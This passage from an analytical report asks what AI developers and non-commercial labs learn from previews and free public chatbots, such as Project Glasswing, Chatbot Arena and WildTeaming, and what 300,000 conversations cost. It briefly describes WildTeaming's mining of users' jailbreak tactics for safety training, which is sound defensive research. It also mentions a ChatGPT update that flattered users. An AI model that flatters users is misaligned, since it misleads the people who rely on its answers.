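OpenAI may have softened the passage. Its site now says it "initially" didn't release GPT-2, while the version quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* lacks that word and calls the caution "disproportionate". With the added word, OpenAI acknowledges that a release followed, which was part of Brundage's point.

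OpenAI probably did overestimate the danger of GPT-2, since the full model has been public since November 2019 and no known disaster has followed. But OpenAI didn't know this in February 2019. It found out by releasing smaller versions first and watching what happened, so Brundage's description of the method is the better one.

### Partner previews in 2026

The preview of Claude Mythos involved something closer to real work. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public because of its ability to find security flaws. The partners were to use it to repair their own systems, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned.

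About six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

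Anthropic also learned that Mythos seldom reported flaws that didn't exist but quite often rated real ones too severely. In Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic needed expert reviewers to learn this, but it could have hired them without any partners.

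The partnership itself was more useful for showing what happens after a model finds a flaw. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, and 75 had been fixed. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A laboratory test of hacking skill can't reveal this delay, because it depends on how much time maintainers have. The delay matters for safety because attackers with a similar model could use the flaws before they are fixed. A grant-funded lab could have learned this from the same volunteers, since they weren't Anthropic's customers.

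Outsiders can check little of the evidence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic said it was following the usual industry practice of giving a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and that it expected many more fixes in that time. The partners also began under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later let them publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

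The preview could not teach Anthropic how people would abuse the model, because the company had picked partners who wanted to defend their own software. In May it said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Working with fifty well-behaved partners could not have shown it when safeguards had become strong enough. Most of the partners were also large firms with money to spend on AI. A lab with no commercial ties might have struggled to recruit them, although a model that finds 400 serious bugs in a company's systems gives that company a reason to take part.

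OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 for a different reason. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Sam Altman told staff the US government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI planned to widen access within weeks, after more evaluations, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 with new flagship Sol model* (2026). Neither account mentions any lesson from the partners. As with the neutral board that academics proposed in 2021, somebody other than the developer had a say in who got early access. But the academics wanted a wider range of testers, while the government wanted to keep a powerful model away from the wrong people. Limiting access to a short list of approved partners is safer, but the developer learns less than it would from a wider group.

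### Free services run by universities and non-profits

A limited release can't show how the general public will use a chatbot. But universities, non-profits and governments have opened theirs to everyone, and some attracted many users.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The group also ran a free demonstration of Vicuna, a chatbot it had made by further training a model from Meta. From these sites it published LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from about 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. Close to half were with Vicuna, which was far from the best model of its time, so a university could evidently attract users with its own chatbot, at least in the first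 excitement about chatbots. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 5% of the conversations, mostly for sexual content.

Chatbot Arena's researchers acknowledged that many visitors were hobbyists and other researchers trying out models. Someone who asks two chatbots the same riddle has little at stake if both are wrong. Like any approval rating, the votes can also favor models tuned to please people. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place in the Arena's ranking, but the version Meta released ranked far lower.

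Arena, which began as a non-commercial project, became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors, and began to sell evaluations to AI developers. This may be what usually happens when a free service becomes popular, because someone has to pay to generate the answers.

The clearest safety result from such services came from WildTeaming, a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 researchers and university colleagues searched the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for tricks that ordinary visitors had used to get forbidden answers, and found about 5,700 distinct groups of tactics. Nobody had asked these visitors to attack anything, so the collection includes some tactics that a red team's instructions would leave out. The researchers combined the tactics into new attacks and built a set of 262,000 training examples, which Ai2 then used in the safety training of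 its Tülu 3 models. Ai2 therefore applied lessons from free users to later models without having a commercial product of its own, although many of the conversations were with OpenAI's models.

Ai2 also lets the public talk to its models on a free website. Since 2025 the site has included OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. When a model repeats a false claim, users can sometimes see where it came from. Companies that keep their training data secret can't offer this.

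Switzerland's Apertus shows how hard it can be to learn from a public model. Two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, with up to 70 billion parameters and training data in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights and documented the training. A non-profit project called Public AI offers a free chat site, and the telecoms company Swisscom provides the model to businesses. But anyone can also download Apertus and run it themselves, and the developers can't see how those copies are used. When it was released, Apertus was also well behind the leading commercial chatbots, which have free tiers too. People have little reason to use it for ordinary questions unless openness or the language matters to them. Those who do use it may be very good at finding faults in Swiss German, but there won't be enough of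 them to reveal rare ones.

Open Assistant, an earlier project, also did not last as a public service. LAION, a German non-profit, collected about 161,000 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,000 volunteers, trained chatbots on them, and opened the chatbots to the public. The organisers declared the project finished in late 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The dataset is public and useful, but LAION no longer had a running service to learn from.

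### The cost of 300,000 conversations

A lab that can attract users still has to pay for the model's responses. By the $3/p$ rule, it needs about 300,000 conversations for a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The cost of those conversations depends almost entirely on what the users are doing.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. GPT-5.6 Luna, the low-cost model in its family, came out in June 2026 at a list price of $1 per million input tokens, according to Qazinform. Output usually costs several times more, so this report assumes $6 per million.

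A short chat might have four questions of 100 tokens and four answers of 400. The model processes the whole conversation again before each answer, so its input is 100, 600, 1,100 and then 1,600 tokens, or 3,400 in total, and its output is 1,600. The chat would cost about 1.3 cents.

For a long agentic task, assume that the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 100 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 from its tools, so the record it must reread grows by 2,000 tokens a step. With $n$ steps, a starting size $s$ and growth $g$, the total input is

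$$ns + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which comes to 11.9 million tokens here. Nearly all of that is text the agent has read before. Developers commonly give a large discount on such repeated text, and the last row of the table assumes 90%.

| Kind of use | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 3,400 | 1,600 | $0.013 | $3,900 |
| Long agentic task, full price | 11.9 million | 50,000 | $12.20 | $3.7 million |
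| Long agentic task, repeated text discounted | 11.9 million | 50,000 | $1.69 | $506,000 |

At ten times Luna's prices, the chats would cost $39,000 and the agentic tasks between $5 million and $37 million. Even $37 million is about 1.2% of the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by late 2025. A small foundation grant could cover the chats.

Checking whether a fix has worked is much more expensive. As calculated earlier, a developer needs nearly ten million ordinary conversations to tell whether it has halved a failure rate of one in 100,000. At Luna's prices, that many would cost about $130,000 as short chats and between $17 million and $122 million as long agentic tasks. A company's customers cover this cost through normal use, so here revenue does provide knowledge that would be hard to get with a grant.

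These are the prices an outsider pays. A lab that ran its own model would pay for chips and electricity, which might cost less per token if the machines were busy and more if they sat idle at night. The figures also leave out the cost of building the model, which is far larger.

### What money doesn't buy

People paid to test a model have less at stake than people who rely on it. A contractor who spends an afternoon on a pretend tax return won't check the total as carefully as someone who has to sign it. The difference is greater for agents, because a firm has to connect the agent to its own accounts and deal with the consequences. A grant-funded lab could give a hospital or a charity free access and a technician to set it up. But the hospital would want to know that the service would still exist in three years, and a lab with a two-year grant can't promise that. Glasswing's partners put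 up with an unfinished model because it found serious vulnerabilities in software they were responsible for, which suggests that usefulness matters more than price.

Free services attract hostile users too, as WildChat's visitors and the Iranian spyware group on Claude's free accounts both showed. But a lab can't choose which kind of hostile user it gets. People who want forbidden stories will try any chatbot with weak rules. Professional criminals and state agencies can choose among the best models, some of which they can download, so they have no reason to use a mediocre one. If a lab did attract them, it would have to answer for what they did on its service. A foundation's trustees might not accept a pensioner being defrauded for the sake of a safety lesson, whereas a company already treats fraud as part of doing business.

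Free services have the most trouble studying long-term users. Emotional reliance and the slow loss of a person's own judgement develop over months with the same model. WildChat didn't require an account, and Chatbot Arena gives visitors a different pair of models each time, so neither could follow one person's relationship with one chatbot. A lab could pay a group to take part for a year, but it then couldn't tell whether they came back out of attachment or for the money.

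Someone also has to be on call when things go wrong. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the damage from an update that made it flatter users, and an academic project may have nobody on duty until Monday. Reviewing sessions takes staff time too. In the agentic example, each session leaves a record of 220,000 tokens, or about 165,000 words, which would take a person some 11 hours to read. At that rate, reading the 3,000 false alarms in the earlier filter example would take 33,000 hours, or about 18 people working for a year. In practice, staff would skim the records, or have another model summarise them and rely on it to keep the important details.
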